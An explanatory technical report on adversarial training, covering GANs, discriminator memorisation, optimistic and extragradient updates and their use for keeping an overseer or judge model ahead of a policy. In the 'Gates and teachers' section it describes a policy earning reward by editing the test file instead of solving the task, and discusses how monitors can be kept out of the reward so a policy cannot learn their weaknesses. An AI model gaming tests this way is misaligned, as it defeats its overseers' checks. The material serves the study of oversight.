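This penalty pulls the steepness towards 1, because the best critic has a steepness of 1 almost everywhere on those lines, whereas the penalty that stops the Dirac-GAN from circling pulls it towards 0. Gulrajani and colleagues tested the method on 200 randomly chosen network designs, using the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier recognises the pictures confidently and finds many different classes among them. With the penalty, 189 designs scored above 5 and 109 scored above 7, compared with 42 and 6 for the standard GAN. They say they chose the range of designs to show where their method works, so these figures don't represent GANs in general.

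*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) limits the steepness by rescaling the network's weights. Each layer of a network can stretch the difference between two inputs, and the effects multiply, so ten layers that each double a difference can magnify it 1,024 times. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. No layer can then enlarge a difference, and with standard activation functions, neither can the whole network. The method needs less computation than the gradient penalty. It also limits the steepness for all inputs, while the penalty covers only the region around the current samples, which moves as the generator learns.

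### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Language models don't receive the gradient that all these methods shape, because they write discrete tokens. A judge's score can be flat around a particular answer without harm, as long as the policy's answers get different scores.

Suppose a judge gives four answers 0.30, 0.43, 0.57 and 0.70. After more training, it is more confident that all four came from the policy, and every logit falls by 7. The scores are now 0.0004, 0.0007, 0.0012 and 0.0021. The order hasn't changed, but the spread has shrunk from 0.4 to about 0.002. If the training algorithm only subtracts the group's average, the policy's updates become more than 200 times smaller.

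GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which brings the updates back to their usual size but magnifies errors in the scores by the same factor. Suppose each score contains a random error of about 0.001. In the first group, the standard deviation is 0.15, so the error hardly matters. In the second group, the standard deviation is 0.0007, so the error is larger than the real differences. If the four answers were equally good, the division would turn pure noise into full-sized updates.

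Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train language models against a discriminator and leave this division out. They also pause the discriminator's training when it becomes too accurate. Using the logit as the reward would be another way to keep the spread, because a shift shared by all the answers disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average. Damani and colleagues considered this but chose the probability D, which is bounded but saturates. Logits are unbounded, so a single extreme answer can dominate an update. They can also be negative, and because the training scheme multiplies the discriminator's reward by a pass-or-fail check, a negative value would penalise the policy for passing.

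*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives the policy's answers nearly identical rewards. Suppose a judge gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, and the policy writes eight answers per prompt. If the policy is right once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of its groups of eight get only zeros, and it learns nothing from them. If it is right half the time, more than 99% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers. Whether the judge is too strong therefore depends on the policy. A less accurate judge that gives partial credit could teach the weaker policy faster, at least for a while.

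### Strength that comes from memorising

A discriminator can also look strong because it has memorised its training data. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2, a high-quality image GAN, on subsets of 70,000 face images. Every run started the same way, but eventually the images stopped improving and FID began to rise, and this happened sooner with smaller subsets. The discriminator's scores for real and generated images drifted apart until they barely overlapped. Judged on the training data alone, the discriminator appeared to be improving, but its accuracy on held-out real images fell as it scored them more and more like generated ones.

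This gives a direct test for memorisation:

r_v = (average score of training images − average score of held-out images) / (average score of training images − average score of generated images).

r_v is 0 if the discriminator scores held-out images like training images, and 1 if it scores them like generated ones. With average scores of 3 for training images, −2 for held-out images and −3 for generated images, r_v is 0.83. An overseer that is strong because it can tell real images from generated ones would recognise the held-out images as real and keep r_v near 0.

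Karras and colleagues mostly used a second signal, r_t, because it needs no held-out data. r_t is the average sign of the discriminator's logit on training images, and they aimed for 0.6, meaning 80% of the training images get a positive score. Unlike r_v, r_t can't be used to tell memorisation from real skill, but both signals prevented overfitting in their tests.

They used the signal to control how much to distort the discriminator's images. Before any image, real or generated, reaches the discriminator, the algorithm may flip, rotate, shift or recolour it, each with probability p. It raises p when r_t is above the target and lowers p when r_t is below it. The generator doesn't learn to copy the distortions as long as p stays below about 0.8. For example, when some images stay upright, the distorted real and generated sets can match only if the generator's images were upright before distortion.

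| Training images | Number | FID without distortion | FID with adaptive distortion | KID without distortion | KID with adaptive distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from museum artworks | 1,336 | 57.3 | 18.2 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.7 | 15.7 | 89.8 | 2.9 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Wild animals | 4,738 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

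KID, shown here multiplied by 1,000, is similar to FID but isn't biased when there are few real images. Lower is better for both. The benefit of distortion depends on how scarce the data are. With all 70,000 faces and their mirror images, every kind of distortion made the results worse.

Weakening the discriminator in other ways didn't work as well. Karras and colleagues found that using a smaller discriminator generally made the images worse, and the discriminator still overfitted. Limiting the critic's steepness doesn't prevent memorisation either. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained Wasserstein GANs on only 1,000 handwritten digits, the critic's objective on training digits diverged from its objective on held-out digits, with both weight clipping and the gradient penalty. This qualifies the advice to train the critic to optimality. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein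 Gradients* (2017) argues that networks can rarely reach optimality, and that a critic that did would overfit the training set.

*Deceive D* (2021) makes the discriminator less confident by labeling some generated images as real. If developers used this method on a judge they meant to keep as a monitor, the judge would learn from false labels.

A judge of language-model answers could memorise in the same way if it sees the same reference answers many times. It would then reject good answers because they differ from the ones it remembers. Damani and colleagues make only one pass through their data, which should limit the risk. Developers can also set aside some reference answers to calculate r_v for the judge.

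### Gates and teachers

An overseer can act as a gate, which decides whether an output is acceptable, or as a teacher, whose scores guide the policy towards better outputs. A perfect discriminator is an ideal gate, but it can't teach the policy anything because it gives all bad outputs the same score. This doesn't matter for a monitor that only has to block bad outputs, so such a monitor can hardly be too strong, as long as its strength doesn't come from memorising.

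A critic that teaches the generator well can likewise be a poor gate. Suppose three real samples lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3, and three generated samples lie at 2, 4 and 5. The generated samples are too far to the right overall, and the best Wasserstein critic gives each sample a score of minus its position, which correctly pushes the generator to the left. But the generated sample at 2 scores −2 and the real sample at 3 scores −3, so a gate using these scores would accept the fake before the real one. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes the same effect. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) shows a case in which the best critic's highest scores lie away from the real data, although its gradients are still useful.

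The gate and the teacher can be separate. Damani and colleagues train a policy to fix bugs in programs, and its reward is the product of two scores. The gate is a set of unit tests, which gives 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. The teacher is a discriminator, which gives the probability that a human wrote the fix. A wrong fix gets no reward, however human it looks, so the discriminator needs to train only on fixes that pass the tests.

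A gate in the reward can be too strict for the policy to learn from, though, because when every answer in a group fails, all the rewards are zero. It can also have a loophole that the policy learns to exploit. In another task from Damani and colleagues, the policy could pass by editing the test file instead of solving the problem. The discriminator learned to recognise the edited files, and because its score was multiplied by the test score, the reward for cheating fell towards zero. When they added the two scores instead, a cheating answer still earned the point for passing. The discriminator was acting as a second gate, and this worked because the cheating was easy to spot.

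A gate outside the reward avoids both problems. For a story-writing task, Damani and colleagues used one language model as a judge during training and a stronger one, with a different prompt, for the main evaluation. The policy gets no reward from the second judge, so it has no direct way to learn that judge's weaknesses, though the two judges may share some. Developers could use a second judge like this as the gate and keep it up to date by training it on saved outputs, without ever using its scores as rewards. They could train the gate for as long as its accuracy on held-out data improves, and stop training the teacher, which provides the rewards, earlier if its scores no longer separate the policy's answers.

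## Do optimistic and extragradient updates stop the cycling?

Gradient penalties and weight decay damp the cycling by changing the overseer's objective. Optimistic and extragradient updates leave f unchanged and replace each player's gradient at the current position with an estimate of its gradient at the next one.

### Stepping against where the opponent is heading

The optimistic gradient method keeps one old gradient in memory. With step size s, the policy's update is

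new x = x − s · (2 · current gradient − previous gradient),

and the overseer uses the same combination with a plus sign. The bracket equals the current gradient plus its latest change, so it forecasts the next gradient by assuming that the same change will happen again.

In the game f(x, y) = xy, the policy's gradient is y, the overseer's bias. Suppose s = 0.1, x = 1, and y has just risen from −0.1 to 0. Plain GDA leaves x unchanged because the current gradient is zero. The optimistic rule forecasts y = 0.1 and moves x to 0.99, so the policy begins to drop trick A before the overseer penalises it. A quarter of a cycle later, y is 1 and x has just fallen from 0.1 to 0. The forecast is now x = −0.1, so the overseer starts to relax its penalty immediately instead of overshooting. Because both players turn slightly early, the path bends inwards.

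In the extragradient method, both players take a trial GDA step, compute their gradients at the trial position, go back to where they started and then step with the trial gradients. This takes two gradient computations per update. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, avoid the second computation by reusing the gradient from the previous trial position. If the weights are unconstrained, their variant is equivalent to the optimistic method.

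### How fast the circle shrinks

A little algebra gives the exact effect on the xy game. Write the pair as one complex number, z = x + iy. A simultaneous GDA step multiplies z by 1 + is, which is larger than 1 in size, so the pair spirals outwards. The optimistic step is

new z = z + 2is · z − is · (previous z).

If every step multiplies z by the same factor λ, then

λ² − (1 + 2is)λ + is = 0, so λ = (1 + 2is ± √(1 − 4s²)) / 2.

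*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) derives the same quadratic for any smooth game, with each eigenvalue of the GDA step in place of i·s. For s = 0.1, the two roots are 0.990 + 0.1i and 0.010 + 0.1i. The second has size 0.1, so its contribution becomes negligible within a few steps. The first has size 0.995, so the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% per step. After 100 steps it is about 0.60 of its starting value, whereas simultaneous GDA increases it to 1.64 times that value.

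Gidel and colleagues show that an extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − s² + s⁴. For s = 0.1, this is almost the same shrinkage as an optimistic step gives, but an extragradient step needs twice as many gradient computations.

Each step shrinks the players' distance to the equilibrium by a fraction of roughly s²/2. Over one full turn, the distance falls by about 27% when s = 0.1, 3% when s = 0.01 and 0.3% when s = 0.001. With very small steps, the forecast hardly differs from the current gradient, so the optimistic method follows nearly the same circle as GDA. Large steps also fail, because the first root grows beyond size 1 when s exceeds about 0.58.

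Optimistic updates can damp the rotation without reducing the overseer's lag behind a steadily moving policy. In the game 2xy − y², the overseer's best response is y = x. Suppose the policy lowers x by 0.01 per step and the overseer's step size is 0.1. Under plain GDA, the overseer ends up trailing its best response by a constant 0.05. Its gradient is then constant too, so the optimistic forecast equals the current gradient and the lag stays at 0.05. Optimistic updates help when the opponent's movement makes the gradient change.

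### What the theorems cover

*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to GANs and proved that in bilinear games, where f is linear in each player's variables, the last iterate ends up close to an equilibrium. Getting closer requires smaller steps. *Interaction Matters* (2018) removed this restriction for games in which both players have the same number of variables and the interaction matrix is invertible. In these games, the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially even if the step size is fixed.

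Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018), in *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, studied more than bilinear games. They call a problem coherent if its solutions are exactly the points that a GDA step never leads away from, wherever the players are. The problem is strictly coherent if the step always leads at least partly towards a solution. The xy game is coherent but not strictly coherent, because the step is always at right angles to the direction of the solution. They proved that GDA with suitably shrinking steps converges in strictly coherent problems. They also proved that extragradient, with exact gradients and sufficiently small steps, converges in all coherent problems and gets closer to a solution with every step.

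Coherence is weaker than the usual requirement that f be convex in x and concave in y, but it still excludes games that matter for oversight. It excludes −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y², the game with a threshold of 3, because the policy's gradient leads straight away from the solution when y = 0. When both players learn at the same speed and s = 0.1, GDA eventually moves them about 10% further from the solution per step, and the optimistic method about 11%. Even with the optimistic method, the overseer has to learn more than three times as fast as the policy for small steps to converge. These theorems also don't apply to the spurious attractors that Hsieh and colleagues constructed, which trap optimistic methods as well.

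### What happened on GANs

Daskalakis and colleagues first trained a generator to find the mean of a bell curve, a problem that reduces to a version of the xy game. GDA circled the answer, while the optimistic method converged. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra discriminator updates all narrowed the circle without removing it, and the extra updates narrowed it the most.

They then trained Wasserstein GANs on 40,000 artificial DNA sequences, each six letters long, drawn from a known distribution. They trained 50 models for each combination of optimiser and learning rate. When they selected models by the discriminator's loss on held-out sequences, plain optimistic training came closer to the true distribution than the non-optimistic methods. Among models taken at the end of training, an optimistic version of the Adam optimiser did best. It also beat ordinary Adam on CIFAR-10 images.

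In both tasks, optimism worked better with one discriminator update per generator update than with five. Daskalakis and colleagues had expected this, because a player's next gradient is harder to predict if its opponent moves several times in between. So optimism is poorly suited to keeping the overseer ahead with extra updates. Raising the overseer's step size instead keeps the one-to-one schedule, and Gidel and colleagues note that their theorems also hold when the players' step sizes differ.

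Mertikopoulos and colleagues tested extragradient on data drawn from a four-by-four grid of small clusters. The generator learned all 16 clusters with the look-ahead step, but dropped some or jumped between them without it. Over eight runs on CIFAR-10, Adam with a look-ahead step also produced better images than ordinary Adam after a warm-up period.

Gidel and colleagues' comparison is the most useful because it includes several methods and two kinds of network. They ran each combination of method and network five times on CIFAR-10, for 500,000 generator updates, and recorded the best Inception score, where higher is better.

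| Method | DCGAN with weight clipping | ResNet with gradient penalty | The same ResNet with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, one discriminator update | 6.05 | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Adam, five discriminator updates | 5.45 | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| Adam with extragradient | 6.38 | 7.90 | 8.47 |
| Adam with reused trial gradients | 5.98 | 7.84 | 8.01 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | 7.98 | 8.18 |

Extragradient did better than ordinary Adam on both the ResNet and the smaller DCGAN, but it used two gradients per update, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation. The two methods that need only one gradient per update did better than Adam on the ResNet but worse on the DCGAN. Averaging the ResNet's weights over training improved the results of every method, although no theorem justifies this for neural networks. Without averaging, the standard deviations across runs were at most 0.17,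 so chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences.

### Resting points that are not solutions

Damping every rotation can let training settle at bad points that some rotations would have kept it away from. Daskalakis and Panageas proved that, with small enough steps, every resting point that is stable under GDA is also stable under the optimistic method, but some are stable only under the optimistic method. They illustrated this with a polynomial that has five resting points, starting each method from 10,000 random positions.

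| Where training ended | GDA | Optimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| local Nash equilibrium | 78% | 35.4% |
| local minimax point that is not a Nash equilibrium | 19% | 29% |
| point where the overseer is at a local minimum | 0% | 25.8% |
| no convergence | 3% | 9.8% |

Daskalakis and Panageas count the second and third kinds of point as failures because they accept only local Nash equilibria as solutions. Under Jin and colleagues' definition, the second kind is also a solution, so GDA succeeded from 97% of starting positions and the optimistic method from about 64%.

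The third point is bad by either definition. Near it, the game looks like

x²/2 + 4xy + y²/2.

The policy's curvature pulls the pair toward the stationary point, while the overseer's pushes it away. At equal speeds the effects cancel, leaving a pure rotation with eigenvalues ±3.87i. Finite GDA steps spiral away from such a point, but optimistic steps spiral in, as they do in the xy game. The overseer then settles where any move would improve its score. A faster overseer would move away from this point if the steps were small enough, because its outward push would outweigh the policy's pull. Developers therefore have reason to keep the overseer faster than the policy even with optimistic updates.

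This polynomial is one constructed example. In another, with ten variables, the optimistic method reached the intended solution from 87% of starting positions, compared with 79.3% for GDA.

### What noise does to the last iterate

These results assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from batches. Suppose every gradient in the xy game has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. One optimistic or extragradient step of size s removes a fraction s² of the squared distance from the equilibrium, while the noise adds about 2s²σ². These balance at a squared distance of 2σ², whatever the step size. With σ = 1, the players typically end up 1.4 from the equilibrium, even if they started at a distance of 1.

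Smaller steps don't help in the xy game, because they weaken the inward pull as much as they weaken the noise. In a game with curvature in both players' directions, the pull shrinks in proportion to s and the noise in proportion to s², so shrinking steps work. This fits Mertikopoulos and colleagues' theorem for noisy gradients, which requires strict coherence and therefore excludes the xy game. Larger batches reduce σ itself but require more computation.

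In July 2026, Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, analysed a simple repair. They add a small curvature for each player and train on

f(x, y) + (τ/2)x² − (τ/2)y².

In the xy game, the squared distance from the solution then settles near σ²s/τ when s is much smaller than τ. With σ = 1, τ = 0.1 and s = 0.001, the typical distance is 0.1. In games whose solution isn't at zero, the extra terms also move the point where training settles, so a larger τ makes training more stable but the answer less accurate. For a neural network, the extra terms would act as weight decay on both models and, like a gradient penalty, could erase some of what the overseer has learned.

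Zheng and colleagues measure error by the gap, the total the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. If developers fix the number of steps T in advance, the guaranteed gap at the last iterate shrinks like T^(−1/4), compared with about T^(−1/7) for the best earlier result under similar assumptions. If developers don't fix T in advance, the guaranteed gap shrinks like T^(−1/5). Cutting it to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps in the first case and 100,000 times as many in the second. The guaranteed gap for the average of all iterates is known to shrink like T^(−1/2), so the same cut takes only 100 times as many steps. All these rates assume f is convex in x and concave in y.

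### Alternation and negative momentum

Plain alternation costs nothing and keeps the xy cycle from growing, but it doesn't shrink it. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, showed in April 2026 how much a small addition achieves. Ordinary momentum speeds up training by repeating part of the last move. Negative momentum undoes part of it:

new x = x − s · (current gradient) − ½ · (last change in x).

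The overseer does the same with its own gradient, computed after the policy has moved. This suppresses the circling more than it slows steady progress. The two must take turns, because with simultaneous updates no amount of momentum, positive or negative, makes the xy game converge.

The methods compare as follows on that game, from a starting distance of 1 with s = 0.1 and exact gradients.

| Method | Gradients per player per step | Extra memory per player | Distance after 100 steps |
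|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1 | none | 1.64 |
| Alternating GDA | 1 | none | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Alternating GDA with negative momentum | 1 | the last move | about 0.9 |
| Optimistic method | 1 | the last gradient | about 0.6 |
| Extragradient | 2 | the starting position | about 0.6 |

Negative momentum saves computation compared with extragradient but not compared with the optimistic method, and here it converges more slowly than either. Its general guarantees match those of the other two methods up to constant factors. Shugart and colleagues prove that if f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, the last iterate converges in a number of steps proportional to κ, the best possible order for methods that use only gradients. If f is merely convex in x and concave in y, they prove that an iterate chosen at random from the run has a small gradient on average, which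 doesn't guarantee that the last iterate has one.

### Optimistic updates for a judge of reasoning

APRM, a method by Juneja and colleagues, applies optimistic updates to two language models, a generator and a judge. The generator turns correct steps of a solution into errors, and the judge, called a process reward model, has to recognise them. The generator gets +1 for an error that the judge accepts, 0 for an error that the judge rejects and −1 for a step that is still correct. The judge gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

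Both players started from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and trained on MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. Half of the judge's training examples were correct steps from those solutions, and the other half were the generator's errors. These errors became subtler over time. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces in a problem about a die. After 3,000, it calculated two conditional probabilities correctly but averaged them without weighting, which gave 1/4 instead of 2/9.

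Juneja and colleagues tested the judge by letting it guide four solvers, which could sample up to five candidates for each step. They compared it with ReST-MCTS, a judge trained on data from a tree search. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, weighting the four sets outside MATH equally.

| Solver | MATH500, ReST-MCTS | MATH500, APRM | Four other sets, ReST-MCTS | Four other sets, APRM |
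|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.6 | 91.4 | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.0 | 91.0 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.2 | 91.4 | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.4 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 46.1 |

APRM brought no improvement on new problems from the training distribution. It gained about three points on the other sets, which is encouraging for an overseer that has to catch unfamiliar errors. The gain over all five sets is 2.3 points, less than the 3.4 that Juneja and colleagues report. Some of their averages don't match the individual scores. For Gemma-3-27B, their averages give a gain of 12.6 points, although the largest gain on any single set is 6.4.

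The judge's scores also worked as rewards. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH500 after training with APRM's scores, compared with 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS judge and 80.0% when rewarded only for correct final answers. The judge still missed some kinds of error, such as applying a theorem whose conditions don't hold.

For the optimistic updates themselves, the relevant evidence is an ablation on three problem sets with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver.

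| Version | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| full method | 85.2 |
| without the entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs | 80.9 |
| without optimistic updates | 79.2 |
| without either | 78.4 |

A six-point drop is large, but Juneja and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so it's unclear how much of it is due to chance. A solver's accuracy also doesn't show whether the generator and judge were cycling.

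The xy game gives some reason to doubt the explanation. APRM trains for 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.000001. In the xy game, 5,000 optimistic steps of size 0.001 would complete less than one turn and shrink the distance by only 0.25%. With a step size of 0.02, they would complete 16 turns and shrink it by 63%. The learning rate alone doesn't determine which case is closer to APRM, because the effective step also depends on how much each network's output changes when its weights change.

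APRM's schedule also limits what the forecast can do. Each player makes five updates while the other stays frozen, so only the first of the five can reflect the opponent's latest movement. That one update can be enough to shrink the xy cycle if each player keeps its old gradient between turns. With s = 0.1, the cycle then shrinks by about 5% per round of ten updates.

### Does APRM's convergence theorem hold?

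Juneja and colleagues also offer a proof of convergence. From each player's objective they subtract 0.01 times its divergence from the starting model, and they add 0.01 times the entropy of its outputs. These two terms make the objective strongly concave in the player's own policy, meaning the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs. From this they conclude that the game is strongly monotone, which means that if the pair of players started from two different positions, small joint updates would always bring those positions closer together, at a rate at least proportional to the distance between them. Gidel and colleagues proved that optimistic updates converge exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium in such games.

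But giving each player a strongly convex loss doesn't make a game monotone. Gidel and colleagues note that convex losses guarantee monotonicity in a zero-sum game but not in general. Suppose one player minimises (c/2)x² + mxy and the other minimises (c/2)y² + mxy. Both losses are strongly convex for any positive c. If y = −x, the players' gradients are (c − m)x and (c − m)y, so when m is larger than c, both players move away from zero forever. If the second loss contained −mxy instead, the interaction would be zero-sum and any positive c would make the game monotone. In general, an interaction has a zero-sum part and a shared part, and the regularisation has to outweigh the shared part.

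APRM probably doesn't meet the theorem's curvature requirement. In a simplified version where the judge can't tell wrong steps from correct ones, the generator writes a wrong step with probability p and the judge accepts any step with probability q. The expected payoffs are pq + p − 1 for the generator and (1 − 2p)(2q − 1) for the judge. Their interaction terms, pq and −4pq, split into a zero-sum part of ±2.5pq and a shared part of −1.5pq. At p = q = 1/2, the two regularisation terms together supply a curvature of only 0.08, but the theorem requires more than 1.5.

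Different step sizes could cancel the shared part in this simplified game, but not in the full game. In the full game, the generator's payoff for a correct step is −1 whatever the judge decides, while the judge's payoff still depends on its verdict. Training may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem also assumes that the players' policies can be adjusted directly, whereas training changes network weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium between policies may not correspond to any setting of the weights, and they don't claim to find one.

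Some equilibria would also not be useful. If only the payoffs are considered, a generator that writes only wrong steps and a judge that rejects everything are in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing. The correct steps in the judge's training data discourage this outcome, but the game in the theorem doesn't include them.

A related proof shows that the regularised generator always gives every kind of error some probability. This only weakly protects against the generator settling on a few errors. With these coefficients, an output worth one point more than another gets about e⁵⁰ times as much extra weight, so the other errors could almost disappear.

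Finally, both players' scores depend on the algorithm that decides whether a step is wrong. It first checks that the new step resembles the reference step in length and wording without copying it. Then it compares the two steps symbolically and numerically, and looks for illegal operations, inconsistent units and unmet conditions of theorems. Juneja and colleagues report that the results hardly change when the thresholds change slightly, but this doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong. Such rules can mistake a valid alternative step for an error. If the judge correctly accepts that step, it loses a point and the generator earns one because of the algorithm's mistake.

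## What went wrong when image generators were trained this way?

Theory alone can't show which of these problems occur in large neural networks. GANs provide the longest practical record. Researchers have trained them since 2014 and could often tell from the images when training had failed.

### Generators that hop between modes

In mode collapse, a generator produces only a few kinds of output instead of the full variety in its training data. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this on data that form eight small clusters, or modes, arranged in a ring. An ordinary GAN put almost all its samples on one cluster at a time. Once the discriminator gave that cluster low scores, the generator moved to another, and it kept moving around the ring without ever spreading out.

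Generators can collapse to a narrow range of samples partly because the generator's gradient is computed with the discriminator held fixed. A generator scores best against a fixed discriminator by producing only the highest-scoring samples, so every ordinary update moves it slightly towards collapse. The gradient doesn't account for the discriminator soon lowering that score.

Unrolling supplies the missing information by simulating K updates of the discriminator before each generator update. The algorithm then calculates how a change in the generator would affect f at the end of the simulation, including the effect of changing how the discriminator updates. Finally, it discards the simulated discriminator and updates the real one with a single ordinary step.

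The game f(x, y) = xy shows why this helps. The policy's ordinary gradient is y. If the simulated overseer takes K steps of size η, it reaches y + Kηx, so f becomes xy + Kηx² and the policy's gradient becomes y + 2Kηx. The extra term adds the curvature that the policy's loss lacked, so the circular path becomes an inward spiral. Extra steps by the real overseer don't have this effect, because the policy's gradient is still computed with the overseer's new position held fixed.

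With ten simulated steps, the generator quickly covered the whole ring. Metz and colleagues then made a harder test by stacking three handwritten digits in the colour channels of each image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They counted how many appeared among 25,600 generated images.

| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
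| one quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| one half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was weakest. Metz and colleagues had to use small networks for this test, because reasonably sized ones produced all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. The computation needed for each training step also grows in proportion to the number of simulated updates, which would be a heavy burden with a judge that has billions of weights. The large GANs described below relied on remedies that need less computation.

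Missing modes can be hard to see. On CIFAR-10, the images looked about equally good with and without unrolling. But when Metz and colleagues searched each generator for its closest match to 1,280 training images, the one trained with ten unrolling steps had the best match for 61% of them, while the ordinary GAN had the best match for less than 1%.

### Discriminators that forget

A generator can keep hopping from one kind of sample to another only if the discriminator again accepts samples it had learned to reject. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, observed this on the ring of eight clusters, where the discriminator at step 3,500 classified the generator's samples from step 3,000 as real.

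Collapse and forgetting made each other worse. While the generated samples were clustered together, the discriminator could separate them from the data by giving higher scores to points further away, whether or not any real data lay there. This pushed all the generated samples in the same direction, so they moved as a group. Using handwritten digits, Thanh-Tung and Tran tracked the scores of a fixed set of old generated images from step 10,000 to step 200,000. An ordinary discriminator's scores for the same image varied as if at random, while a discriminator with a gradient penalty consistently scored them below 0.5.

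*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) independently gave the same explanation. Each new version of the generator gives the discriminator a new task, and learning that task overwrites what the discriminator learned from earlier ones. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it uses only the current generator's samples.

One remedy is to replay old samples. Thanh-Tung and Tran tried this on a Dirac-GAN with a larger discriminator. When they trained the discriminator on the real data and only the current generated point, it learned a slope that gave high scores to everything on the far side of the real data. When they added one old generated point, it learned a peak at the real data and training settled, apart from small fluctuations. They doubted that replay would be efficient for images, because the number of samples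 needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension.

They preferred to teach the discriminator something that stays useful as the generator changes. A gradient penalty at real images makes the score flat there, while the ordinary loss pushes it up, so each real image becomes a local peak. A discriminator with such peaks can reject old and new fakes for the same reason, so it needs to retain less. In the two-weight Dirac-GAN, the penalty erases everything the discriminator has learned, but only because that discriminator is a straight line and, unlike a larger network, can't have a peak.

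A simpler change that also helped was to give real images ten times as much weight as generated ones in the discriminator's loss. When Thanh-Tung and Tran did this on CIFAR-10, the average Inception score over ten runs rose from 2.05 to 3.38, and its standard deviation fell from 0.91 to 0.08.

### BigGAN's sudden collapse

In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained GANs with two to four times as many weights as earlier ones and eight times the batch size. These models, BigGANs, raised the best Inception score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 52.5 to 166.5. But scaling up made training unstable. Models with smaller batches had run for a million steps, whereas the larger models typically collapsed after 150,000 to 300,000. When a model collapsed, its image quality fell from its best to its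 worst within a few hundred steps.

Brock and colleagues tracked statistics of the weights, gradients and losses, looking for one that would warn of a collapse. The most informative were the three largest singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly a layer can stretch its input. In a few generator layers, usually the first, the largest value grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. But it didn't cross a consistent threshold beforehand, and limiting it didn't prevent the collapse.

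Their settings already favoured the discriminator. Its learning rate was 0.0002, four times the generator's, and the discriminator took two steps for each generator step. They had tried one to six, and two worked best. To find out what would prevent a collapse, they resumed training from 10,000 or 20,000 steps before it and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| raise either learning rate | immediate collapse |
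| lower the discriminator's learning rate | immediate collapse |
| lower the generator's learning rate | sometimes a delay of over 100,000 steps, but the images stopped improving or slowly got worse |
| more discriminator steps | no effect, or a delay at a similar cost |
| freeze the generator | the discriminator stayed stable |
| freeze the discriminator | the generator collapsed at once |

When Brock and colleagues froze the discriminator, its loss rose above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. These experiments are strong evidence that a discriminator must not fall behind, but they also show that favouring it isn't enough. Brock and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Even a best-responding discriminator may not guarantee stability, or something may have kept this one from reaching its best response. One possible obstacle is memorisation, since the discriminators were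 over 98% accurate on training images but no better than chance on held-out ones.

Strong regularisation stopped the collapse but lowered the Inception score. A gradient penalty of the standard strength, 10, cut the score by 45%. A strength of 1 still prevented sudden collapse, but cut the score by 20%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, involved a similar trade-off. This is probably because flattening the discriminator's scores keeps them from changing sharply when the generator is updated, but also makes the discriminator less sensitive to fine detail.

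Brock and colleagues therefore let training collapse and kept a checkpoint from shortly before. This worked because they could measure image quality without relying on the discriminator. More data may be a better remedy, since their models stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps when trained on 292 million images.

### How much depends on tuning

By 2017, researchers had proposed many new GAN losses, often with better scores than the original. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven kinds of GAN with the same computational budget. They tried 100 random settings for each GAN on each of four image collections, then repeated the best setting 50 times with different starting weights.

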